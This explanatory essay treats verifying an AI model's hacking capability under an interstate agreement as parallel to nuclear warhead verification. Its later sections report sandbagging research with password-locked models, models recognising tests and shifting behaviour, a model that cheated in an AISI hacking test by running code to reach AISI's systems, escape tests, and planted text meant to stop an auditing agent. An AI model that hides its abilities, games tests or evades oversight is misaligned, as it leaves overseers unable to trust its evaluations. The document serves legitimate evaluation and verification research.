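Hiding the tasks as well as the weights requires secure two-party computation, in which two parties calculate a result from their secrets without showing them to each other. The classic example is the millionaires' problem, which the Google team solved with an enclave but cryptographers can solve without one. Suppose Alice and Bob each have between one and ten million dollars. Bob sets out ten locked boxes, numbered one to ten, each with a slot in the lid. He keeps the key to the box that matches his own wealth and destroys the other keys. Alice puts a slip in each box, marked "yes" if she has more millions than the box's number and "no" if she doesn't. If Bob has four million and finds "yes" in box four, he knows that Alice is richer but not by how much, and Alice doesn't know which box he opened.

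An AI model needs multiplication as well as comparison. Suppose x is one of A's weights and y is a number from B's question. Before the test, the two sides prepare random numbers a and b and their product c. They split each number in two, so that neither side knows any of them in full. They then reveal d = x − a and e = y − b, which look random, and use

xy = c + d·b + e·a + d·e

For example, if x is 7, y is 6, a is 3 and b is 10, then c is 30, d is 4 and e is −4, and the sum is 30 + 40 − 12 − 16 = 42. Each side works out its own part of the sum, so the answer also stays split. The random numbers hide the secrets in much the same way that the preloaded bubbles hide a warhead's neutron count. (In practice the numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so d and e reveal nothing at all.)

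Every round of multiplication requires the two sides to exchange messages, and steps such as comparing numbers usually need several exchanges. Multiplication takes up most of the computing in an ordinary language model, but *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) finds that the other steps use the most resources under encryption.

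Another approach is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. B would send encrypted tasks, A would run its model on them, and only B could decrypt the answers.

Both methods are extremely slow, whereas an enclave adds only a few per cent to computing time. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) puts secure computation at about five minutes per token for a seven-billion-weight model. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) presents a homomorphic system that processes 128 tokens with an eight-billion-weight model in about six minutes on one GPU. At five minutes per token, a break-in task of 10,000 tokens would take 35 days, and a hundred such tasks would take more than nine years unless the two sides ran them in parallel.

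A model capable of breaking into well-defended networks would probably be much larger. Das and colleagues reviewed 62 systems that hide the questions, the weights or both. The largest model any of them had run under standard cryptographic protection had 13 billion weights, and they estimate that the largest commercial models are nearly 100 times that size. They project that a model with 70 billion weights would need minutes to hours of computing for each token under such protection.

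Most of these systems also assume that both parties follow the rules, even if they try to learn what they can. A dishonest state could break the rules, much as a dishonest Bob could keep two keys. Protocols that withstand cheating exist but require more computation.

Buchsbaum and colleagues tested one of these protocols in 2018. They proposed secure computation for tests that must hide the questions from the developer and the model from the tester, and they compared it with the zero-knowledge protocol for warheads. In their trial, a lender's model predicted the return on a loan without the lender seeing the customer's finances or the customer seeing the model. The calculation took 15.4 seconds, but the model had only 32 decision trees with 16 endpoints each.

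Even if a test is perfectly hidden, a developer who submits many slightly different models can learn about the questions from which models pass and which fail. Buchsbaum and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each score before comparing it with the limit. They prove that a set of n questions can then serve for roughly n² models. By their formulas, however, reliably distinguishing models ten percentage points above the limit from those ten points below would take about six million questions, so the result is of little use to B, which has only a hundred tasks.

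Their trial also used three computers, and the protection held only if no more than one of them cheated. A and B could each run one, but someone else would have to run the third. A neutral state could do this without seeing the weights or the tasks, so it would be easier to find than a third party trusted with both. But if that state secretly sided with A or B, the protection would fail.

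## Confirming that the tested model is the declared one

None of these methods would help State B if State A put the wrong model into the test. State A could submit a weak model, let it fail most of the hundred break-in tasks and go on using a stronger one. Warhead inspectors have a similar worry, because the host could swap a container after a barrier correctly confirms that it holds a warhead but before anyone takes the warhead apart.

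### From the missile to the dismantlement room

Nuclear verification addresses this problem with a chain of custody, which means establishing where an item came from and tracking it from then on. *Chain of Custody, Tags, Seals & Tamper-Indicating Enclosures*, a guide from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, distinguishes tags, which identify an item and can be as simple as a serial number, from seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container.

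In Hecla and Danagoulian's procedure, inspectors pick a golden warhead on an unannounced visit to a missile base, and both sides guard it on the way to the dismantlement site. There the hosts take apart this warhead and the one under test behind curtains, in an area that nothing can enter or leave. They then remove the curtains and let the inspectors in to check that the cores in the marked boxes match.

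Each stage depends on the one before. If a container spends one night unsealed and unwatched, no later check of its seals can show what happened that night. Engel and Danagoulian note that laboratories have tried other seals with random patterns, like the glitter seals in Norway. However, Johnston and Warner found most seals easy to spoof.

If the chain of custody breaks, measuring the warhead again would help to restore it. *Templating as a Chain of Custody Tool for Arms Control* argues that templates have fallen out of favour as a way to prove that a warhead is genuine, because they seem intrusive and the data are hard to store, but that they could still maintain confidence in an item as it moves. A template made at the missile base would only have to match the container that arrives at the plant. This check would expose a dummy, but probably not a swap for another warhead of the same type.

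Researchers have not settled how much monitoring is enough. British and American specialists raised the question in 2010 during a visit to replica weapon bunkers at Sandia, and the National Nuclear Security Administration still listed it as a research subject in its review of work up to 2015. Vavrek and colleagues add that nobody can fully solve the problem of choosing an authentic template without classified knowledge of how a country handles its stockpile.

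### A hash in place of a seal

An AI model is a file, so its host can identify it with a hash, just as an enclave identifies its software. Scher and Thiergart propose comparing hashes at different stages of a model's life. For states A and B, this would work as follows:

1. A declares its model by sending B a hash of the weights and a hash of the code that runs them.
2. When the test begins, the enclave loads the weights, calculates the hash itself and reports it in its attestation. B checks it against the declaration.
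3. Computers that later run the model for real work calculate the hash in the same way, and B compares it with the one from the test.

Scher and Thiergart add that this is unlikely to be secure on ordinary computers, which A could program to report any hash it liked.

A warhead template match is statistical, so the two sides have to agree how large a difference to accept. Copies of a model file are identical, so their hashes match exactly and the parties have no margin of error to negotiate. SHA-256, a standard hash function, has 2^256 (about 10^77) possible outputs, so the chance that a different model would match by accident is negligible.

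The check also takes little compute. At two gigabytes per second, a realistic speed for one processor core, hashing a model with 744 billion one-byte weights takes about six minutes. In the design described in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, the enclave hashes the model once, at startup, and reuses the result for every answer.

But a hash cannot measure similarity. Further training usually changes almost every weight slightly, which produces a completely different hash. B could not tell from the mismatch whether A had corrected the model's spelling or taught it to hack. Compressing a model to make it cheaper to run also changes the hash. According to Scher and Thiergart, developers often modify a model between an outside test and its release. They suggest a secure log of changes, which could show that one model derives from another with only a few alterations.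 Even a small alteration might add a dangerous skill, however, so B would probably want a new test.

The hash also has to cover everything that shapes the model's answers. Developers can change how a model behaves with an adapter, a small extra set of weights that leaves the original ones untouched. *Trusted Model Environment* hashes the base model and its adapter together. If A and B hashed only the base model, A could pass the test, then add an adapter trained on break-ins, and the hash would still match.

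### A stronger model somewhere else

Even if every hash matches, A could declare a model that completes 15 of the tasks, run it openly and keep an undeclared one that completes 60. B therefore needs a complete list of A's models, just as a treaty that capped all warheads would require a complete list of warheads.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* proposes a way for states to keep such a list without showing it to each other. Each warhead has a "passport" with an entry for every event, such as a move or a repair. An entry has eleven fields, including the time, the location, the people responsible and the hash of the previous entry. The hashes link the entries in a chain, so the owner cannot rewrite an old entry without breaking the links that follow.

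For each entry, the owner sends the other state a commitment and a zero-knowledge proof that the entry follows the treaty's rules, which might set how long a journey may take or where dismantlement may happen. There are few nuclear bases, so if the United States hashed a location by itself, Russia could hash the name of every base until it found a match. The owner therefore adds a secret random number to each field before hashing it. It then hashes the results in pairs, hashes those in pairs, and so on until a single value remains, which is the commitment. Later, the owner can reveal one field, along with a few of the intermediate hashes, to prove what that field contained while hiding the rest.

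At agreed intervals, each state may challenge some of the other's entries. Suppose the United States has recorded maintenance on a warhead at Pantex. Russia picks that commitment and asks for the location, the operation and the link to the previous entry. It learns that a warhead had maintenance in Texas and which earlier commitment belongs to the same warhead. Russia cannot tell how many warheads the commitments cover until it makes such challenges.

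In the prototype, preparing and making a proof took about 37 minutes, and checking it took 23 milliseconds. The proposal's storage estimate is based on 10,000 updates a day. At that rate, the owner would need about 260 computers running constantly, while the other side could check a day's proofs in four minutes. The system uses an American and a Russian hash function side by side, so it stays secure if either one is sound.

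The records could still be false, so the proposal relies on the databases that both states already keep for their own use. According to the proposal, the states have good reasons to keep these accurate, since somebody might steal a mislaid warhead and the other side might detect false records by satellite.

States could list AI models in a similar way. An entry might contain the hash of the model's weights, the hash of the model it was derived from and the date of its last test, and the rules might forbid running an untested model. In a challenge, an entry would be chosen at random and A would have to load that model into an enclave. But A could copy a model in minutes and leave the copy off the list, without the danger of losing track of a bomb, so the list would need to be tied to something physical.

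### Counting chips and repeating training

Baker and colleagues propose tracking chips, focusing on AI development that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. If B knows how many chips A has and how A has used them, A would struggle to train a large model in secret. Inspectors would check the locations and owners of a random sample of chips from the factory until their destruction, much like the chain of custody for warheads. A would declare how it had used its chips, and sensors such as power meters would help B judge whether the declared work accounted for all of the chips' activity.

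B also has to confirm that the declared training produced the declared model. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. B would pick random pairs of consecutive checkpoints, and computers that both sides trusted would rerun the training from the first checkpoint in each pair to see whether it produced the second. The final checkpoint should have the same hash as the tested model.

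Suppose a training run has 1,000 such stretches and B repeats 20 of them, using 2 per cent of the original computation. If A faked 100 stretches, B has an 88 per cent chance of repeating at least one of them. But if A joined the end of one genuine run to the start of another, only the join would be false, and B would have a 2 per cent chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest adding quick tests of every stretch, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights. Somebody also has to examine the training code, because A could submit a program that overwrites the weights with finished values hidden in the data, and repeating that program would give the declared result every time.

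*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), a newer proposal, records every update instead of occasional checkpoints. It multiplies each table of weights by a fixed table to get a much smaller one, then hashes it and adds it to a signed log. It also repeats randomly chosen updates. A false update that leaves the smaller tables unchanged has to alter many weights, which makes it easier to catch when the update is repeated. This made training at most 19 per cent slower on a model with about two billion weights, but the model that Pour Demain tested is about 370 times larger. The practical version also assumes that the trainer cannot tamper with a disguised program that signs the log, which is a strong assumption when the trainer is a state.

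A could still hide a data centre. Baker and colleagues consider a state that builds one underwater to hide it from satellites. It might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of this, and somebody there might reveal it. Secrecy is also difficult because large AI projects need many people (OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4), although automation could reduce that number. Scher and Thiergart suggest that intelligence agencies might notice a powerful secret model from its effects on the economy or the military. But they list hacking, which A and B have agreed to limit, among the uses that may be hard to detect.

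### Training after the test

A might submit its best model and then train it further on break-ins. The test result would still be true of the old weights, but A would be using new ones. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an agreement could require deployed models to run in enclaves that check the hash. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a spot check that does not need an enclave. The host commits to every intermediate number in a calculation, and the inspector follows a random path from the output back to the input, checking each step against the committed weights. Either method could catch A using the new weights in a declared service, but not on machines that B does not know about.

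Counting chips is less useful here, because extra training can take far fewer chips than the original run. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their methods might miss small-scale computing. If A had 100,000 chips and B could account for their work only to within 2 per cent, B would not know what 2,000 of them were doing. Pour Demain's test of a very large model used only eight chips. Baker and colleagues think that security features inside the chips, or devices that record the data passing between them, might detect such small uses because they would not have to infer a chip's work from its power consumption.

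If A is willing to declare its changes, B can trace them. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a method for customers who pay a cloud company to train the company's secret model on their data. The company publishes a hash of the model before signing a contract. During training, it also hashes the inputs and results of each block of the calculation, and an enclave checks some of the blocks. The hashes of neighbouring blocks must be consistent, forming a chain back to the published hash. B could use a similar chain to confirm that a new model was the tested one plus the declared training, and then decide whether to test it again.

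### The same weights with better tools

A model can also become more dangerous while its weights, and therefore their hashes, stay the same. It might complete 12 of the hundred tasks today and 25 next year because somebody has written better hacking software for it.

The parties could hash the software too. Scher and Thiergart already want the code that runs the model in the test to match the code in use. Comparing the hashes would reveal a change to A's declared system, but a model that can run commands can use any program on the computer it controls, including programs written after B's test.

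A warhead that held four kilograms of plutonium at its inspection will hold practically the same amount a year later, but an AI model's pass would need an expiry date, because newer tools might reveal capabilities that the first test missed. The hash at least makes the test easy to repeat, since B can return with those tools and be sure that it is testing the same weights.

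## Why showing that a capability is absent is harder than showing it is present

When a model fails a break-in task, it may lack the ability, or the inspectors may not have found a way to bring it out. Warhead inspectors face a similar ambiguity when a detector registers nothing.

### Five measurements on two containers

The National Nuclear Security Administration lists five measurements that could confirm a dismantlement, which ends with the fissile material in one container and the high explosive in another:

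1. The fissile-material container holds fissile material.
2. The fissile-material container holds no high explosive.
3. The explosives container holds high explosive.
4. The explosives container holds no fissile material.
5. The fissile-material container holds all of the warhead's fissile material.

Confirming that a material is present is the easiest of these, because a signal above an agreed threshold is good evidence that the container holds some of it, though not that it holds all of it. Confirming absence is harder, because shielding such as lead can hide plutonium. The Administration says that a missing signal cannot prove absence but can provide significant confidence.

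For the fifth measurement, inspectors could work by elimination. They would search the room, the explosives container and everything that leaves, and if they found no fissile material, they would infer that it was all in the right place. Existing instruments can do this, but the inspectors have to decide which places to search and then measure all of them. Measuring the full amount directly in one container would avoid the search, but in 2015 the technology was still incomplete.

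Shielding doesn't help a host who wants a dummy to pass as a warhead, since it makes the dummy look even emptier. State A, by contrast, wants its model to pass as weak, so it gains from anything that hides an ability. Showing that the model can complete more than twenty of the hundred break-in tasks is like an attribute test, while showing that it cannot is like searching the explosives container for plutonium. A clumsy prompt or a missing tool can hide an ability as lead hides plutonium. So can sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability in a test, either by its own choice or because its developer trained it to.

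### Fifty failures in a row

Suppose that State B gives A's model fifty break-in tasks and the model fails them all. If it could complete a fraction p of all such tasks, the chance of fifty straight failures would be (1 − p)^50. B can rule out any value of p that makes this chance less than 5 per cent. The largest value that B can't rule out is the 95 per cent upper limit, which for n failed tasks is

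p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Tasks, all failed | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a model fails every task in a test, the 95 per cent upper limit on its success rate is roughly three divided by the number of tasks, so lowering that limit tenfold takes ten times as many tasks. Even a small success rate can matter, because a model that gets into one network in a hundred would have a 95 per cent chance of getting into at least one of 300.

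One success shows that a model can sometimes break in, provided that it did not cheat. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) describes a hacking test that a setup mistake had made impossible to pass. The model kept trying to cheat, and even ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. If that had worked, the model might have recorded a pass without doing the task, although under a limit on hacking B might reasonably count the attack as a success anyway.

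With the limit set at twenty tasks in a hundred, B has to rule out a success rate of 20 per cent or more. In a test of a hundred tasks, B can do so with 95 per cent confidence only if the model completes 13 or fewer. B can be equally confident that the model is over the limit only if it completes 28 or more. Any score from 14 to 27 would be a "cannot tell", like those the teams at Rocky Ridge could give. This caution would put honest hosts at a disadvantage, because a model that can complete 15 per cent of such tasks would score 13 or lower only about one time in three.

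These figures assume that the tasks are a random sample of those the agreement covers. If the fifty tasks were ten variations on each of five problems, fifty failures might provide little more evidence than five, for which the upper limit is 45 per cent. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* reports that models' performance can vary greatly between areas of hacking, so a low score in one area is not enough to judge a model's ability in the others.

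### The best method counts

The agreement limits the best performance of A's model. If p(m) is the model's success rate with method m, its capability is

C = max p(m)

where the maximum covers every possible method. A high score with any one method shows that C is high. A low score with one method, or with twenty, puts no upper limit on C, because another method might do better. This resembles the warhead inspectors' search "everywhere", except that nobody can list the places to look.

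With plain instructions, the model completes eight of the hundred tasks, which gives an upper limit of 14 per cent, comfortably under the cap. With better elicitation, it completes thirty, which gives a lower limit of about 22 per cent, over the cap. Both calculations are correct, but only the second is relevant to C.

Real tests can miss abilities that another elicitation method would reveal. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI testing, argues that a claim about a model's abilities describes only a test configuration if it omits the elicitation method. It cites 2024 work by METR in which, on certain autonomous tasks, changing the elicitation made much more difference than switching to another version of the model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, by Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), one worked example raised a small, honest model's score on a set of reasoning puzzles by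 10 percentage points, and an example from a programming test raised it by the same amount.

In its early review, from 2024, AISI tried to elicit a model's capabilities by writing better prompts, adjusting the model's settings, giving it extra training, getting past its safeguards and building software around it. AISI admitted that it was a long way from claiming to reach the "ceiling" that a well-motivated actor could achieve. Its testers have had more practice since then, but models have also become better at using tools, so there is more to elicit.

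Refusals can also change the result. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives figures from an AISI test of whether models could escape a simulated closed environment without triggering an alarm. The testers used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off, but it still refused to try in 64 per cent of runs. In the weakest environment, it succeeded in 45 per cent of the runs in which it tried. Counting refusals as failures would lower that to about 16 per cent. If the limit were 20 per cent, the verdict would depend on how the parties had agreed to count refusals.

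Trying many methods can make the host's model look as if it is over the limit when it isn't. Suppose A's model can complete 15 per cent of the tasks whichever method B uses, and B tries twenty methods on a hundred tasks each. If the scores vary independently, the best of the twenty will average about 22 per cent, which is enough to put the model over the limit. AISI avoids this by using separate tasks for elicitation and testing. B should choose its best method on practice tasks and then use only that one on the hundred that count.

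### Models trained to fail

Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested how well people can tell a weak model from a strong one that is holding back. One team prepared five models. It trained two, Cedar and Oak, to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the team show that the ability was still there. The other three were not holding back, but the team made them look suspicious. Baobab used too many double negatives, Maple switched languages while reasoning, and Yew was a small model padded with layers that did nothing, to make it look large.

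A second team had 160 person-hours to find which models were sandbagging by reading their answers, trying different prompts and checking their internal numbers for signs of deception. It then had another 80 hours when it could also train the models on worked examples. The table gives the team's estimate of the chance that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | Before training | After training |
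|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Held back on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Held back only on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

Before it could train the models, the team judged only Oak correctly and wrongly recommended Cedar as the only model fit for release. With training, it judged only Cedar and Maple correctly. It ran out of time to train Oak on hacking puzzles, the only tasks on which Oak was holding back.

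The checks on the models' internal numbers had flagged Cedar from the start, but the team did not trust them, partly because Baobab's double negatives also triggered them. Yew really was weak, yet the testers were almost certain that it was hiding something. An honest State A could be wrongly suspected in the same way.

Training removed sandbagging much more reliably than the team detected it. Training on a single worked example from the same test restored both sandbaggers to full performance. In this respect, extra training resembles the outside neutron sources that help warhead inspectors deal with shielding. However, training Oak on reasoning puzzles did not improve its hacking, and neither did training the models not to refuse requests. B would therefore have to train A's model on break-ins, using examples that are not among the hundred test tasks.

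Training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging. Baobab gained 10 points on a hard science test, which kept the team suspicious of it. This ambiguity matters less for a treaty than in the game, because B does not need to decide whether A's model is sandbagging. The agreement limits the model's best performance, so a gain from training counts whether or not anyone hid the ability beforehand.

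The gain has to reflect real ability. Most of the models became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses after one example, because the opponent always played the same moves and they could copy the winning ones. Training can also add an ability instead of uncovering one. Oak's score on the hacking puzzles rose by about 35 points with training, but by only 13 with the password. A could complain, with some justification, that B had taught its model to hack, so the agreement would have to specify how much training B may use.

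Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, recovered hidden abilities without extra training. In eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, they set one internal signal close to the level it has when the model performs honestly. This closed 94 to 101 per cent of the gap between the sandbagged and honest scores, about as much as training does. Scores stayed low until the signal came close to its honest level, which helps to explain why gentler adjustments often fail.

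Their method transferred well from one subject to another. A setting tuned on school science questions also recovered knowledge that the models were withholding in a more sensitive field. The method did not transfer between ways of producing the underperformance, and the signal differed depending on whether the cause was an instruction in the prompt, extra training on examples, or training by trial and reward. B would also need to know the signal's level when a model answers honestly, which is easy to find out when the researchers made the lock themselves and much harder when A made it.

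### Models that suspect a test

A model might also hold back without being trained to. To do this on purpose, it would have to recognise when it was being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that, in 96 per cent of cases, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended.

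A model can consider the possibility without acting on it, and the test did not measure capability. There is some evidence of effects on behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own audit found signs that awareness of a test had shaped one of the model's choices in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. Anthropic said little about how the choices changed.

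*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, using a scenario designed to tempt it into a dishonest shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected the previous version, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment was a few days' work on a single scenario and measured honesty, not skill, but it shows that one sentence about testing can now change what a model does. If a model expected a high score to get it shut down, such a sentence could well lower its score.

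Reading a model's written reasoning is one way to catch it deciding to fail a test, but models need to write down less than they used to. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without any written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. Deciding to get an answer wrong probably takes much less thought than solving these problems.

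To rule out this kind of deception, Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* proposes testing whether a model can work out its own situation and get around oversight, two abilities it would need to scheme. A model that fails these tests is very unlikely to be able to scheme successfully. DeepMind applied this argument to the Gemini models of the time, but it would be hard to apply to a model that already thinks about being tested 96 per cent of the time. The argument also depends on showing that the two abilities are absent, and a model able to hide its hacking skill might hide them as well. Nor does it protect B against A, because a developer can train a model to fail without the model understanding its situation.

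Developers qualify their own claims that a capability is absent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation that they might have stronger ones than the company believes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

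### Testing the test on known models

Inspectors checked the AVNG by measuring plutonium whose mass and isotopes they already knew. B could check its AI test in the same way, by running models of known ability through the same enclave, with the same tasks and the same elicitation. This is the best available answer to the worry about absence, because it lets B measure how often its methods miss an ability that is there. It could work as follows:

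1. A and B choose several public models, some weak and some strong, and test them openly for as long as they like.
2. A separate team trains copies of the strong models to underperform, using as many different techniques as it can, and keeps the passwords.
3. The enclave runs all of these models and A's model in a random order and applies B's full elicitation to each.
4. The enclave reports whether each model is above or below the limit. If it reports a weak model as above or a locked strong one as below, the test has failed and A's result does not count.

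The locked models matter most because a test that recognises a strong, cooperative model has been shown to work only when nothing is in the way, like a detector that finds unshielded plutonium. The locked copies are like plutonium behind lead. Entering the password shows that they still have the ability, so a "below" result must be a mistake. Taylor and colleagues accepted a model as a sandbagger only if the password raised its score by at least 10 percentage points on at least one task, and they used statistical tests to rule out luck.

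The weak models are hard to choose. An inspector can confirm that a container is empty, but Taylor and colleagues had no reliable way to confirm that a model had truly lost an ability. They therefore required their honest models to score no more than five points below the originals. For a treaty, the safest weak models would be small ones that never had the ability, rather than strong ones from which someone claims to have removed it.

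Calibration would also reassure State A, which can't see the hidden tasks and has to trust that they are as hard as agreed. Suppose a public model completes about ten in a hundred break-in tasks in the open tests. If it completes forty in a hundred of B's hidden tasks, those tasks are too easy and A has grounds to reject the result. A score of seven or thirteen could be due to chance.

Calibration is more informative when B tests its methods on more locked models. If the methods unlock all of them, the formula for failed tasks gives the upper limit on how often they would miss one. One worked example unlocked both sandbaggers in Taylor and colleagues' final game, but the upper limit for two models is 78 per cent. For the eleven models that Le and colleagues unlocked, it is 24 per cent. B would need 59 to bring it under 5 per cent. A state could afford to make 59, since the team can produce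 many from the same few originals, although similar copies would provide less evidence than 59 independent models.

B could also calibrate on A's own model. Inside the enclave, B would measure the model, train a copy to fail, and check that its methods restored the copy to at least the original score. This would show that B's elicitation works on a model of that size and design, which public models may not resemble. It might also expose hidden code that lowers only the scores of A's model, if that code stopped B's methods from working on the copy. A would have to let B train the model's weights, but they would never leave the enclave.

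### What known models leave out

A calibration applies only to items like the ones used for it. TRADS estimated the plutonium in a thin plate quite accurately, but its estimate for a solid ball was only about an eighth of the true amount. Similarly, an AI test calibrated on models that hold back in one way may miss a model that holds back in a new way.

The upper limits above assume that A's method is a random draw from the methods B has practised on, but A would choose its own. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning. Their rules also barred the first team from training its models to evade checks on the models' internal numbers, a restriction A would not face. If A knew which kinds of locked model B used, it could look for a kind B had left out, so B would need to keep adding new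 kinds and hide some of them.

Tests of sandbagging detection cannot yet include a model that chooses on its own to underperform and whose real ability is known. Researchers can instruct or train a model to underperform, but then the motive comes from them. Taylor and colleagues think that a model that reasons about its strategy could be easier to catch, because it might give itself away, or harder, because it might resist attempts to draw out its real ability.

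Worked examples are harder to get for the strongest models. In the auditing game, they came from a more capable model, one of Anthropic's Claude Opus series. If A's model is the most capable in the world, B has no stronger model to write them and has to rely on human experts. Those experts can demonstrate only break-ins they know how to do, but the most worrying ability would be one that no human has.

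Finally, a model's "known" ability is only the best performance anyone has obtained from it so far. VNIIEF could compare the AVNG's readings with the certified masses of its plutonium sources, which did not come from the AVNG. Models have no such certificate. The password restores a locked model's original abilities, but those were measured only with the methods available at the time. If those methods missed an ability in the original model, they would also miss it in every locked copy, and the calibration would still show no error.

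## Keeping the inspector's elicitation methods secret while using them

State B has to hide its elicitation methods as well as its choice of locked models. But it has to use its best methods on State A's model, in an enclave that A has approved.

### What the inspector would hide

B would bring the hundred break-in tasks, the prompts, the software around the model and the worked examples for extra training. The software might include hacking tools and a program that lets the model take notes and try again after a failure. The worked examples are probably the most sensitive, since each one shows a complete break-in.

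If A saw any of this, it could train its model to fail in exactly those conditions. Bucknall and colleagues argue that testers have reason to hide their metrics as well as their questions, because a developer who knows the metric can optimize for it. For example, if A learned that B counts a break-in only when the model finishes within 200 steps, A could train its model to take 250, lowering its score without reducing its ability.

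A would also learn about B. If B's software exploited an unpublished flaw in a common program, A would discover that B knew of the flaw, and could fix its own computers or attack other people's. In some fields the test material is itself dangerous. Beers and Toner give the example of bioweapons information, which testers would need to keep from a model's owner.

Some knowledge gets out however well B hides its methods. Suppose A has honestly tested its model, found that it completes eight tasks, and then receives a verdict of "above". A now knows that a much better method exists and has a reason to look for it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) similarly warns that checking a model can uncover properties nobody knew it had and so advance a rival's capabilities.

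Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors might publish some of their methods, so that outsiders can look for faults, and keep others confidential as a deterrent.

### Trial and error without looking

Elicitation normally depends on reading what the model did. Anyone reading the transcripts would notice if a model was refusing to try, as Claude Mythos 5.2 often did in AISI's escape test, and would look for a way round the refusal. An inspector who saw only the result "below" would not know that the model had refused. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that with wider access testers miss fewer dangerous abilities, but that it raises security concerns.

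In the simplest design, B writes the whole procedure beforehand and the enclave runs it without anyone reading anything. B could first choose its methods on practice tasks, as METR (2024) recommends, and the enclave could repeat an automated version of this selection on A's model. It might try two hundred prompts on practice tasks, train the model on worked examples, and then run the hundred scored tasks with whichever combination did best in practice.

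Such a procedure could be quite effective, because extra training was the most reliable way to counter sandbagging in the auditing game and does not require anyone to read a transcript. It would work less well on a model that needs unfamiliar software. Baker and colleagues say that writing a test entirely in advance can require a challenging degree of foresight. OpenAI writes in its guidance on outside testing that special software for each task and each system would be ideal but is impractical at present.

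### An agent that forgets

An AI agent inside the enclave could adapt the methods to A's model. It would read the transcripts, notice the refusals, rewrite the software and try again, and the enclave would erase everything afterward. Baker and colleagues point out that operators can wipe an agent's memory but not a human inspector's. In 2025 they were unsure when agents would be capable and reliable enough, but agents have improved a lot since then.

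The closest working example is the agent in *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026), which runs in an enclave, reads a company's secret files and answers an outsider's questions about them. It can reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", and a fixed filter blocks anything else. Rowstron tried it on the code behind 21 published computer science papers, and it could tell when somebody had supplied the wrong code. The trial shows that an agent can judge secret material without disclosing it, but it did not test whether an agent can draw out an ability that a model is hiding, which is harder than judging code.

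Two features of Rowstron's design would need to change for a test between A and B. The host alone holds the key to the full log of the agent's reasoning, so that it can prove later what happened. In an elicitation test that log would contain B's prompts, so it should open only with keys from both states. The prototype can also send its questions to a more capable commercial model outside the enclave, which exposes some of the secret files to that model's owner, so B's agent would have to run entirely inside the enclave.

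A could also train its model to attack the agent, for example by ending each failed attempt with text that persuades the agent to stop looking. Rowstron considers it infeasible to keep an agent from reading planted instructions and relies on the log to prove that the host planted them. *Auditor in a box*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong about a similar prototype, points out that if the agent is an open model, an attacker can practise on an identical copy until the attack works. It suggests choosing at random among several models when the test begins, so that one attack has to work on all of them. B could instead keep its agent secret, but then A would have to accept more code it could not read.

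Erasing the agent also erases anything it discovered about eliciting A's model. This is necessary because a new prompt taken out of the enclave could reveal A's secrets. B's staff would therefore start the next inspection knowing no more than before.

### People who see filtered outputs

Human inspectors can learn from one inspection to the next only if the enclave lets them see something. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a way to control what they see. Its threat model starts with the risk that testers with access to a model's internal calculations could extract the developer's trade secrets. In the proposed setup, the model runs in an enclave, and testers study it through a standard interface that provides measurements without revealing the weights. Everything they take out passes through a controlled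 exit that limits how much they can extract. The paper offers three arrangements that divide trust differently between the parties.

McCann-Sayles and Verma describe four tools in the architecture that Pour Demain proposed. Testers can record the numbers inside the model as it works, change those numbers to observe how its behaviour changes, see which sections of a very large model handle a given input, and measure how sensitive an answer is to each part of the input. Le and colleagues recovered hidden abilities by changing these internal numbers. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, argues that outside testers need such access because models increasingly recognise tests, sometimes without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

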